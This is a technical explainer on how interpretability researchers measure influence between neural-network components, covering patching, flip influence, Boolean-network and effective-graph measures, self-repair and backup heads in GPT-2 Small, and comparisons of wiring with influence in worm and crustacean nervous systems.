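All of these scores measure effects on the final output. To find out how two components are related, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri restore them together. If E_uv is the effect of restoring both u and a later component v, the weight of the edge from u to v in their direct-influence graph is the average over examples of

E_uv − E_u.

The edge weight, E_uv − E_u, is how much restoring v adds once u has been restored. A large positive weight is taken as a sign that v passes on part of u's effect, but two tiny networks cast doubt on that. Let u and v each be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first network, v copies u and the output copies v. Restoring u automatically restores v, so E_u and E_uv are both 1 and the edge has a weight of 0, even though v passes on all of u's effect. In the second, u and v are not connected and the output is their sum.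 E_u is 1 and E_uv is 2, so the edge has a weight of 1 even though v passes on none of u's effect.

Subtracting v's own effect as well would give −1 for the relay and 0 for the unconnected pair, which separates the two cases. But a negative value only shows that the effects of u and v overlap, so two components that do the same job in parallel would also have a negative value.

The full graph takes a lot of compute. With 12 layers and 10 tokens, the residual stream has 120 positions to patch and 7,140 pairs in which one position comes before the other. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri therefore mostly used a graph that requires no extra runs, in which an edge is the correlation between two components' patch effects across examples. However, two components can correlate because a third one affects both. Another version uses partial correlation, which removes whatever the other components explain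 linearly.

They then tested whether the graphs that take little compute identify real influences. They ranked candidate edges on half of their examples and patched 50 edges from each group on the other half. The average influence score was 0.373 for edges chosen by correlation, 0.305 for those chosen by partial correlation, 0.122 for random edges and 0.102 for low-ranked ones. Correlation thus seems useful for deciding which pairs to patch. Measures of mediation, which the graph is supposed to show, varied more.

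Their classification results are harder to interpret. A classifier given only the edges identified which of two corruptions had produced a graph with 100% accuracy, and shuffling the edges reduced its accuracy to about chance. But a classifier given only the text of the prompts also reached 100%, so the first result doesn't show that the edges describe a circuit. The graph's sparsity isn't evidence of a circuit either, because the researchers kept only the five strongest outgoing edges of each component.

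A more direct approach is to disturb one component and see how another changes. On a single prompt, *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* set each sparse autoencoder feature in one layer to zero, recorded how the features in the next layer changed, and kept the strongest effects. On the prompt "Copyright (C", this produced a few chains of related features, including one for text inside parentheses and another for words that begin with C.

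The evidence for the parenthesis chain is fairly good. Ablating it in an unrelated sentence about the programming language Lisp lowered the probability of ")" from 42.2% to almost zero, while ablating a control chain of the same size lowered it by only 3 percentage points. The evidence for the C-word chain is weaker. After "a new report from C", ablating it removed almost all of the 14.9% probability of "NET", but so did ablating the control. Ablating everything except the chosen features turned the output into nonsense, so none of the chains was a complete circuit.

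### Patching weights instead of activations

A component can have a large patch effect just because it relays a signal that an earlier component computed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights instead of activations to find where training has stored an ability. They take a base model and a version of it that further training has made better at following instructions. They give both models the same input and replace the weights of one head or MLP neuron in the base model with those from the trained version.

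Copying activations and copying weights can give different results, as in a chain of two units with one weight each. In the base model, the weights are 0 and 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 0. In the trained model, both weights are 1, so the same input gives an output of 1. Copying either unit's activation from the trained model into the base model changes the output to 1. Copying the first unit's weight does the same, but copying the second unit's weight has no effect because it is 1 in both models.

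Following instructions affects a whole response, so the logit of one token is a poor measure of success. The researchers instead compare the residual stream with and without an instruction and average the differences to get a direction. Let F be the similarity between a model's internal state and that direction. A component's score is the average of

(F of the patched base model − F of the base model) / (F of the trained model − F of the base model).

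If F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the trained model, and copying one head's trained weights into the base model raises F to 0.3, that head recovers a fifth of the difference.

Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues again use a gradient. They multiply each weight's change by the slope of F with respect to that weight, then add up the products for each component. They run the exact test only on heads and the most promising candidates. Their results suggest that early components carry the trained change, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into a response.

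Weight patching can only locate differences between two models. It won't reveal an ability that the base model already had, however important the weights behind it are. It can also miss changes that work together. If both weights in the chain were 0 in the base model, copying either one alone would leave the output at 0, and the gradient would be 0 too.

### Flip influence

When a unit has only two possible states, there is just one intervention to try. The flip influence of unit i on unit j is the probability that reversing i changes j. For a network with recorded states, we can calculate it for every pair of units as follows:

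1. Record the network's state on a sample of inputs and turn each activation into +1 or −1, for example by taking its sign.
2. In one recorded state, reverse unit i and leave all the other units alone.
3. Compute the next state from both the original and the altered version, and note which units differ.
4. Repeat this for every unit and every recorded state. The influence of i on j is the share of states in which j differed.

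The result is a flip-influence graph, a directed graph with a number from 0 to 1 on each edge. The name isn't standard, but the techniques it uses are old. One step is one update of all the units in a recurrent network, or one layer in a layered network. The procedure suits recurrent networks whose units are near one of two values most of the time.

With 100 units and 1,000 recorded states, the procedure makes 100,000 flips. It doesn't have to recalculate every sum from scratch because, as *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) notes, flipping a unit changes each target's sum by twice the connecting weight.

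For units that output the sign of a weighted sum, there is also a simple formula. Let w be the weight from i to j, and let R be the rest of j's sum, including any constant. Reversing i changes the sum from R + w to R − w or the other way round. These have different signs exactly when R is closer to zero than w is, so

flip influence of i on j = P(|R| < |w|).

A larger weight makes the condition easier to meet, but the other inputs determine how often it is met. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) uses a similar argument for random networks whose units are 0 or 1. In these networks, the rest of the sum has to fall in an interval that starts at zero and is as wide as the weight.

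#### Unequal weights with equal influence

The majority unit from earlier outputs the sign of 3a + 2b + 2c. With all eight combinations of ±1 equally common, its inputs have these influences:

| Input | Weight | Possible values of R | Flip influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −4, 0, 0, 4 | 1/2 |
| b | 2 | −5, −1, 1, 5 | 1/2 |
| c | 2 | −5, −1, 1, 5 | 1/2 |

The weight on a is 50% larger than the others, but all three inputs have the same influence. In the 4-2-1 unit, the largest weight is twice the next largest, and its input has all the influence.

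#### An influence that the network never uses

Now suppose a unit outputs the sign of 4a + 2b + c + 4, where a is −1 throughout the data and b and c vary freely. The 4a and the constant cancel, leaving 2b + c, so the output always equals b.

Reversing a changes the sum to 8 + 2b + c, which is always positive, so the output changes whenever b is −1, which is half the time. The flip influence of a on this unit is therefore 1/2, even though none of the unit's behavior in the data depends on a changing. The flip influence of b is 1 and that of c is 0.

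Other interventions on a give different results. Mean ablation and resample ablation, which uses a unit's value from another recorded state, both replace a with −1, the value it already has, so they have no effect. Zero ablation makes the sum 2b + c + 4, which is always positive, so it has the same effect as the flip. Comparing resample ablation of each unit with the flip influences would therefore reveal connections that could have an effect but never do in the data.

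Whether a's influence is an error depends on why we are measuring it. The influence doesn't help explain the unit's behaviour on the recorded inputs. But if a detected something missing from the sample, like the rare phrase described earlier, flipping a would show what effect it could have.

### Influence in Boolean networks

The same quantity appears in the mathematics of Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. *Influence and Dynamic Behavior in Random Boolean Networks* (2011) defines a variable's influence as the probability that reversing it changes the function's value when all the inputs are random. This definition counts every possible state equally, whereas the procedure above uses only the states that a network actually visits. For the sign of 4a + 2b + c + 4, the influence of a is still 1/2, but that of b falls from 1 to 1/2 because b has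 no effect when a is +1.

A Boolean network connects many such functions, so that each unit's next state depends on the current states of others. Stuart Kauffman and René Thomas introduced these networks in 1969 and 1973 to model how genes regulate one another, according to *On the Boolean Network Theory of Datalog* (Trinh, Benhamou and colleagues, 2025). The usual influence graph has an edge from unit i to unit j if reversing i changes j's next state for at least one state of the network. Each edge has a sign that shows the direction of the change. A flip-influence graph also records how often the change happens.

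Exact influences are rarely practical to calculate in a large network. Parmer and Radicchi (2023) point out in *Dynamical Methods for Target Control of Biological Networks* that the number of configurations grows exponentially with network size, so researchers use approximations. The simplest is sampling. With 10,000 independent random states, the standard error of a flip influence is at most 0.005, but the sample will probably miss an effect that occurs once in a million states.

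#### The effective graph

Biologists have used a related measure to study how much of a gene network's wiring matters. In an effective graph, each connection has a score from 0 (never matters) to 1 (always needed). *The effective graph reveals redundancy, canalization, and control pathways in biochemical regulation* (Gates, Correia and colleagues, 2021) analysed 78 experimentally validated models and found that redundant pathways were common.

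The score depends on how many inputs we must know to be sure of the output. *Effective Connectivity and Bias Entropy Improve Prediction of Dynamical Regime* describes the calculation, which finds the smallest sets of input values that determine the output and averages their sizes over all input patterns. This average is called effective connectivity, a narrower use of the term than in neuroscience. It equals the total number of inputs only for functions like XOR, where every input must be known.

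Any two inputs that agree determine the sign of 3a + 2b + 2c, so two inputs are always enough, and each input has an effectiveness of 2/3. The flip influence of each is only 1/2. The measures differ when all three inputs agree, because reversing any one of them doesn't change the output, but we still need to know two of them to be sure of it.

*The effective graph*, a 2020 conference abstract by the same team (Gates, Correia and colleagues), analyzes a model of breast cancer. When the researchers left out connections with an effectiveness of 0.4 or less, the cancer drugs in the model no longer had a path to cell death, the desired outcome. Several weak routes might still add up to a useful effect, but the wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strong each route is.

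In a model of flower development in the plant *Arabidopsis*, *CANA*, a software package for these calculations, found several inputs that never affect their targets, including one from a gene to itself. Redundancy also occurs outside biology. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* notes that most connections in random Boolean networks are wholly or partly redundant.

*Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks* gives the clearest figures, covering 63 models. Even units with ten or more inputs typically had an effective connectivity of about 1.5, and no unit reached 3. The paper concludes that these units never need more than three regulators, but that is too strong because effective connectivity is an average. A unit that turns on when any of its ten inputs is on has an effective connectivity of about 1.01, since at least one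 input is usually active and that alone turns the unit on. But we have to know all ten inputs to be sure the unit is off.

### What flips miss

#### Graded activations

Flipping requires two states, but most artificial units have many. Suppose a unit ranges from 0 to 10 and the next unit responds only when the first exceeds 8. If we treat every positive value as "on" and represent "on" with a typical value of 3, flipping the first unit between 0 and 3 never changes the next unit, so the connection appears to have no influence.

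The amount of information lost by binarising activations depends on the network and the question. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) studied eight neurons in a language model. Their on/off states predicted fairly well which tokens most needed the MLP layer's nonlinear processing, but their exact activations contained further information about how much of that processing each token needed.

Gao and colleagues tried to restrict each unit in their weight-sparse transformers' circuits to two values. They used a step between the values that gradually sharpened during training, and measured how much the task loss rose. At a fixed total number of parameters, the loss rose less in models with more nonzero weights, but models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits. Smaller circuits may therefore rely more on exact values. If so, their flip-influence graphs would leave more out.

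Before building a flip-influence graph, researchers can check whether a network's signs alone carry its computation. *The Sign Code* (2026) uses one intervention that reverses the signs of some neurons' activations but keeps their sizes, and another that keeps the signs but replaces the sizes with random numbers. If a network does badly under the second intervention, its signs alone don't carry the computation. In the same paper, a simple classifier using only the signs in one hidden layer tracks the accuracy of the whole model, but a classifier can extract information that the network itself uses in some other form.

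#### Joint effects

A single flip also can't detect inputs that matter only together. Golbert (2025), in *Practical Boolean Backpropagation*, trains networks whose units are essentially "or" gates. If such a gate is off, turning on any one relevant input turns it on. If two of its inputs are on, flipping either one alone does nothing, because the other keeps the gate on. Golbert's faster training method ignores these joint cases to save computation. A network trained this way still recognised handwritten digits with 75% accuracy after half an hour on a laptop.

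A unit can depend jointly on many inputs even when each one has little influence on its own. Suppose a unit outputs the majority value of 101 independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Reversing one input changes the output only if the other 100 split evenly, so each input has a flip influence of about 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 would remove every edge into the unit, even though the inputs fully determine its output. Weak edges in a flip-influence graph therefore do not establish that a computation is sparse.

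Flipping every pair of inputs would find some of these effects, but 101 inputs have 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triples. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, as it does when researchers patch several transformer components together.

#### Effects over several steps

A one-step graph contains only direct influences. If a sets m and m sets d, the graph has no edge from a to d, although a determines d two steps later. Following a path of edges can reveal such indirect influences, but a path can also exist where there is no influence. Suppose b copies a, c takes the opposite value, and d outputs the sign of b + c + 0.5. In the states that occur, b and c always cancel, so d is always +1. Reversing a reverses both b and c, so they still cancel. The graph shows an influence of 1 from a to b and to c, and of 1/2 from each of these to d, yet a has no influence on d.

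For large random networks, single steps are a better guide. A disturbance tends to die out if each reversed unit causes less than one further reversal on average, and to spread if it causes more. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) applies this condition to networks of binary neurons and finds that, in a network with two stable levels of overall activity, disturbances can die out at one level and spread at the other with the same weights. *A characterization of the Edge of Criticality in Binary Echo State Networks* (2018) estimates the number of further reversals as 2p(1 − p)k, where p is the share of units that are positive and k is the number of targets per unit. With four targets per unit, the estimate is 2 when half of the units are positive and 0.38 when 95% are.

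*Influence and Dynamic Behavior in Random Boolean Networks* proves that, over a limited number of steps, the average influence in such networks grows or shrinks approximately as a power of its one-step value. If a flip changes 1.5 units on average after one step, it changes about 5 after four steps, and if it changes 0.5 after one step, it changes about 0.06 after four. The result relies on random wiring, in which two paths from the same unit rarely meet again soon. Training can create paths that meet and cancel, as in the network with a, b, c and d, so for a trained network it is safer to run the flipped state forward for as many steps as the question requires.

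## When do interventions give the wrong answer?

An intervention shows how an altered network behaves, which may not reflect how the intact one works. The simplest problem is redundancy. When two inputs can each keep an "or" gate on, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both turns the gate off. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Backup heads and self-repair

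Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They used the sentences about John giving a drink to Mary and measured the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Removing all three mover heads, which copy the right name, lowered the margin by only 5% because other heads then supplied the name. The researchers called the eight of these with the largest direct effects backup name movers. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

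*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. It also made later MLP layers, which normally lower the answer's logit, lower it by less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

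In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads while models read ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head raised the right token's logit. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

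Some self-repair happens without a backup component switching on. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much each of a set of later units contributed. Let λ be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is neutral, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. Each later unit's contribution was close to a straight line:

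contribution = c + γλ.

If c is 0.5 and γ is −1, the unit contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is neutral and 1.5 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models might call this unit a backup, but it was responding to the signal all along. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise.

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 units with a negative slope counterweights. They had selected units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The straight-line fit holds only for λ between −1 and 1.

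A truly dormant backup is harder to detect. Suppose a network outputs a + b + n, where a is normally 1, b is ReLU(1 − a), and n is always 0. In the intact network, b and n are both 0, the output is equally sensitive to each, and removing either leaves the output unchanged. If a is removed, b becomes 1 and keeps the output at 1, while n stays at 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores based on this kind of information from the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

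### When disrupting and restoring disagree

Activation patching can disrupt a component in the clean run or restore it in the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how the two results are related. Let Y(m, b) be the output when the component is in state m and everything that bypasses it is in state b, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Then

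disruption effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

restoration effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0).

The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0).

The disruption effect is therefore the restoration effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the restoration effect as the component's own effect, because nothing else in that run carries clean information. But researchers usually rank components by the disruption effect, which also depends on the rest of the network.

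| Output | Disruption | Restoration | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if m or b is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Disruption misses the component when either signal is enough, and restoration misses it when the output needs both.

The interaction is zero if the component or everything that bypasses it is the same in both runs, or if their effects simply add. Otherwise its size depends on how far each moves and how curved the output is. If the residual stream changes by δ_m because of the component and by δ_b because of everything else, then for a smooth output

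interaction = δ_mᵀ H δ_b,

where H is the output's average matrix of second derivatives over the states between the two runs. For example, if the output is (m + b)², the curvature is 2 everywhere. Changing m by 1 and b by 3 gives an interaction of 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that they do. In GPT-2 Small, the attention heads ranked almost identically under disruption and restoration (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For the task with John and Mary, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was only 0.15.

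Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, whose circuits they know in advance. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs tested, so a method that succeeds on these transformers may still fail on trained models.

#### What the interactions revealed in GPT-2 Small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt and found that one mover head had the largest restoration effect of all 144 heads, at 2.58 logits. Disrupting that head lowered the margin by only 0.29, because its interaction was −2.28, and it ranked 12th by this measure. The four backup heads that behave most like mover heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by disruption.

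Restoration made different mistakes. Nine heads help detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. Disruption ranked all nine among the top 26, but restoration ranked only one that high because these heads' signals are of little use in a run where no name repeats.

The results also complicate the backup explanation. Disrupting the mover heads increased the effect of one backup head from 0.05 to 0.31, as we would expect of a backup. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble mover heads had about the same effect with or without the disruption. Their negative interactions must come from other parts of the model.

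Groups of heads also interact in ways that no score for a single head could show. Disrupting the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while disrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since disrupting them alone lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is disrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and disrupting them too raises the margin by 1.08.

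### States that no input produces

Ablation can also put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits, can then distort the measured effect. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and a head directly contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the stream smaller, normalisation might multiply what remains by 1.02. The logit would then fall to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. With a factor of 1.04, the logit would rise to 15.08 and the head would look harmful.

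Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the small model Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Rescaling amplified the remaining signal on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. They estimated that, across models, rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they consider this a rough figure.

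Rescaling can't account for all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 Small still showed about 80% of their growth in importance.

The replacement value also determines how much of a signal an ablation removes, and whether it reverses it. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. On the true statement, setting the value to 4 removes the signal, and setting it to 2 reverses it. Zero ablation more than reverses it, because 0 is twice as far from the midpoint as 2 is, which gives λ = −2 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. For a neuron with values 1 and −1, zero ablation gives λ = 0 and only removes the signal.

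Mean ablation requires a choice of dataset. Wang and colleagues could not average over their ordinary prompts, because a name repeats in every one and the average would preserve that information. They averaged over prompts with three different names instead.

### Changing the metric or the method

A yes-or-no metric can miss a component's effect even if nothing compensates for the component's removal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a model that adds up its components' outputs and answers with the sign of the total, where removing one component leaves the others unchanged. Suppose three components each contribute −0.5 on one input and 1 on another, and a constant adds 0.5. The totals are −1 and 3.5. Removing any one component changes them to −0.5 and 2.5, so both answers stay the same.

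On the input with a total of −1, ablating one component raises the total to −0.5, so the answer, which is the total's sign, stays the same. Patching in that component's value from the other input raises the total to 0.5, so the answer flips. Ablating all three components also flips it. Ablation removes a component's current contribution, while patching adds the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Ablating one component at a time therefore misses any component whose current contribution is smaller in magnitude than the total. Measuring the total instead of its sign would reveal the effect.

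These assumptions don't hold exactly in a transformer, where later layers respond to the change, but Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small trained transformer. Patching the output of one MLP layer flipped 85% of answers, while ablating the weights that produce it still left 57% of answers correct.

The circuit found can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two methods that estimate patching effects from a backward pass. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56.

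Many of these circuits weren't specific to their tasks. With one method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP layers, which the model seems to need for almost everything. A collapse in performance after removing a circuit therefore shows that the model needs those components, but not that they are specific to the task.

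Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but they changed from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit.

### Patching a direction the model doesn't use

Researchers often patch only one direction in a layer's activations to try to isolate a single feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can have the intended effect on the model's output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

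The paper's example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x. The hidden units have values x, 0 and x, and the output adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in information from an input of 5. Patching the first unit alone doesn't change the output, because its outgoing weight is 0. Patching the middle unit alone doesn't either, because it is 0 on both inputs. But patching along the direction that gives these two units equal weight moves the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as we would expect if this direction carried the input.

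Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that controls which of the two names the model prefers. In the table, 100% means that a patch removed the whole margin on average:

| What they patched | Reduction in margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
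| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that can affect later layers | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The single direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer, which is suspicious. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions in its activations can't affect the output. If the model really uses the chosen direction, removing the part that can't affect the output should make no difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

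Whether such a result is an illusion is debatable, because it depends on how we divide up the network. In the three-unit example, we could describe two of the units using the patched direction and the direction perpendicular to it. The patched direction then contributes x to the output, the perpendicular direction contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. The last two cancel, so the patched direction can be described as carrying the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small network are arbitrary, but argue that the same redescription is less plausible in a transformer because it would have to mix the activations of different components. Their evidence does show that an effect on the output isn't enough to establish that the model normally uses a direction.

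### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to remove components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, and testing every subset of the 26-head circuit would take about 67 million runs per prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. They found little with random subsets, but when they deliberately searched for subsets that produced large differences, the results differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's normal margin.

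Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, needs far fewer runs. It starts with a set of components that researchers already consider important. It then measures the effect of ablating each remaining component before and after removing that set, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. When Gong and colleagues removed the three mover heads, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model.

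The starting set has to be right, though. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing. The evidence from other models is also weaker. The heads the method selected were more useful than random ones in all eight models tested, but more useful than the next most obvious candidates in only five.

These are the numbers of runs for one prompt in GPT-2 Small, or for one clean and corrupted pair when patching:

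| Test | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ablate each head once | 145 |
| Ablate each head before and after removing three others | 284 |
| Disrupt and restore each head | 290 |
| Ablate each head with zero, its mean and one resampled value | 434, once the means are known |
| Resample each head from 15 other prompts | 2,176 |
| Ablate each head and every pair | 10,441 |

Resampling takes several draws (McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts), and a resampled value may still be an unnatural match for the rest of the network. Researchers can try several replacement values to see whether a conclusion depends on the choice, but they won't find a backup component this way if they still remove one component at a time. Holding normalisation fixed adds almost no computation, but it removes only one source of distortion.

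Li and Subramani also removed random sets of components with the same size and mix of types as each circuit. This control shows how much damage any removal of that size would do, and it requires one more evaluation per random set. Removing other tasks' circuits is a stricter test, but researchers have to find those circuits first.

Tests on new inputs take more human work because someone has to write the prompts and often matching corrupted versions. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Some heads attended to the extra mention in a way the original analysis hadn't covered. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also tests this circuit on variants of the original prompts.

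*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets an even stricter standard. It counts parts as fully unimportant only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.

### Does the circuit look too sparse or too dense?

Redundancy makes a circuit look too sparse when researchers disrupt components one at a time. Restoring components one at a time also makes it look too sparse, because this misses components that work only in combination. Mean and resample ablation can miss signals that are the same on every input, and a narrow set of prompts can miss anything needed only for other prompts. Yes-or-no metrics hide small contributions that add up.

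Checking that a circuit can do the task alone may not reveal these omissions. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller version of their circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer. It looked better than the fuller circuit by this test, because its margin was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the fuller circuit's was off by 0.46.

Replacement values that push a network into unnatural states can make a circuit look too dense, because they break computations that don't depend on the information under study. Zero ablation is especially prone to this, and it can also hide a real effect because of rescaling. A circuit meant to be specific to one task becomes larger when it includes components that every task needs. Patching directions can add pathways that the model never uses.

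A circuit that includes a dormant backup is too dense if the aim is to describe what the intact model does on a given set of inputs. But a circuit meant to predict what will happen when someone removes a component needs the backup, and is too sparse without it.

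## What did neuroscientists find when they compared wiring with influence?

Neuroscientists have compared wiring with influence most thoroughly in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Since the 1980s they have had a nearly complete map, called a connectome, of the connections between these neurons. It includes chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that excites or inhibits another, and gap junctions, which let electric current pass directly between neurons.

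The wiring map did not show which connections mattered. Researchers killed neurons with a laser to find out which ones a worm needs to escape from a touch. The sensory neurons that detect a touch on the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. The escape depends on only one of those classes, which the sensory neurons reach through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For a touch on the head, the key link is two of 58 synapses.

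### Can a wiring diagram reveal function?

Randi and colleagues trace the motivation for mapping connectomes to the idea that nothing defines a neuron's function better than its inputs and outputs. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) is more cautious, arguing that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

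Much of the evidence that wiring isn't sufficient comes from a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated one of its circuits, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Their simplified model had three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from 0 (no synapse) to 100 nanosiemens (enough to dominate the receiving neuron). They also used five or six versions of each neuron, with different electrical properties, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

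About 20% of these circuits produced bursts in the right order. Of those, 452,516, or 2.2% of all the circuits tested, also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst. Within this group, six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The exception was the synapse from the second neuron in the sequence to the third, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of cases. Most synapses still covered the full range among circuits whose rhythms were within 10% of each other on every measurement.

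A rhythm is therefore weak evidence of how strong any one synapse is. Knowing the synapses isn't enough to predict the rhythm either, because circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different properties. Synapses still matter, since almost 98% of the combinations failed, but the effect of each one depends on the other synapses and on the neurons it connects. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* examined 100 versions of a similar model that had different parameters but similar outputs. Changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the neurons' own properties, which a connectome doesn't record.

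Recordings can be ambiguous as well. In *Understanding Brains* (2015), Eve Marder recalls recording from three types of neuron in this cluster with Judith Eisen. They realised to their "horror" that nine different circuits could explain what they saw. They found the right one by using light to inactivate neurons, one at a time and in pairs.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured influence directly in the heads of 113 worms. They engineered the worms so that light would activate a neuron and active neurons would glow more brightly as calcium built up inside them. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and watched how the others responded. They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and measured 23,433 directed pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs. They measured each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times.

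For each pair, they compared the second neuron's responses with its activity in recordings without stimulation. They classified the pair as connected if the two reliably differed. They used a separate test to find pairs in which any difference was reliably small, and classified these as non-connected. Many pairs passed neither test.

Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed the test for a connection. The threshold allows about 5% false positives, so up to about 65 of these connections may not be real. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because the researchers could detect inhibition only in neurons that were already active. The same kind of test would miss an inhibitory connection to a silent ReLU unit in an artificial network.

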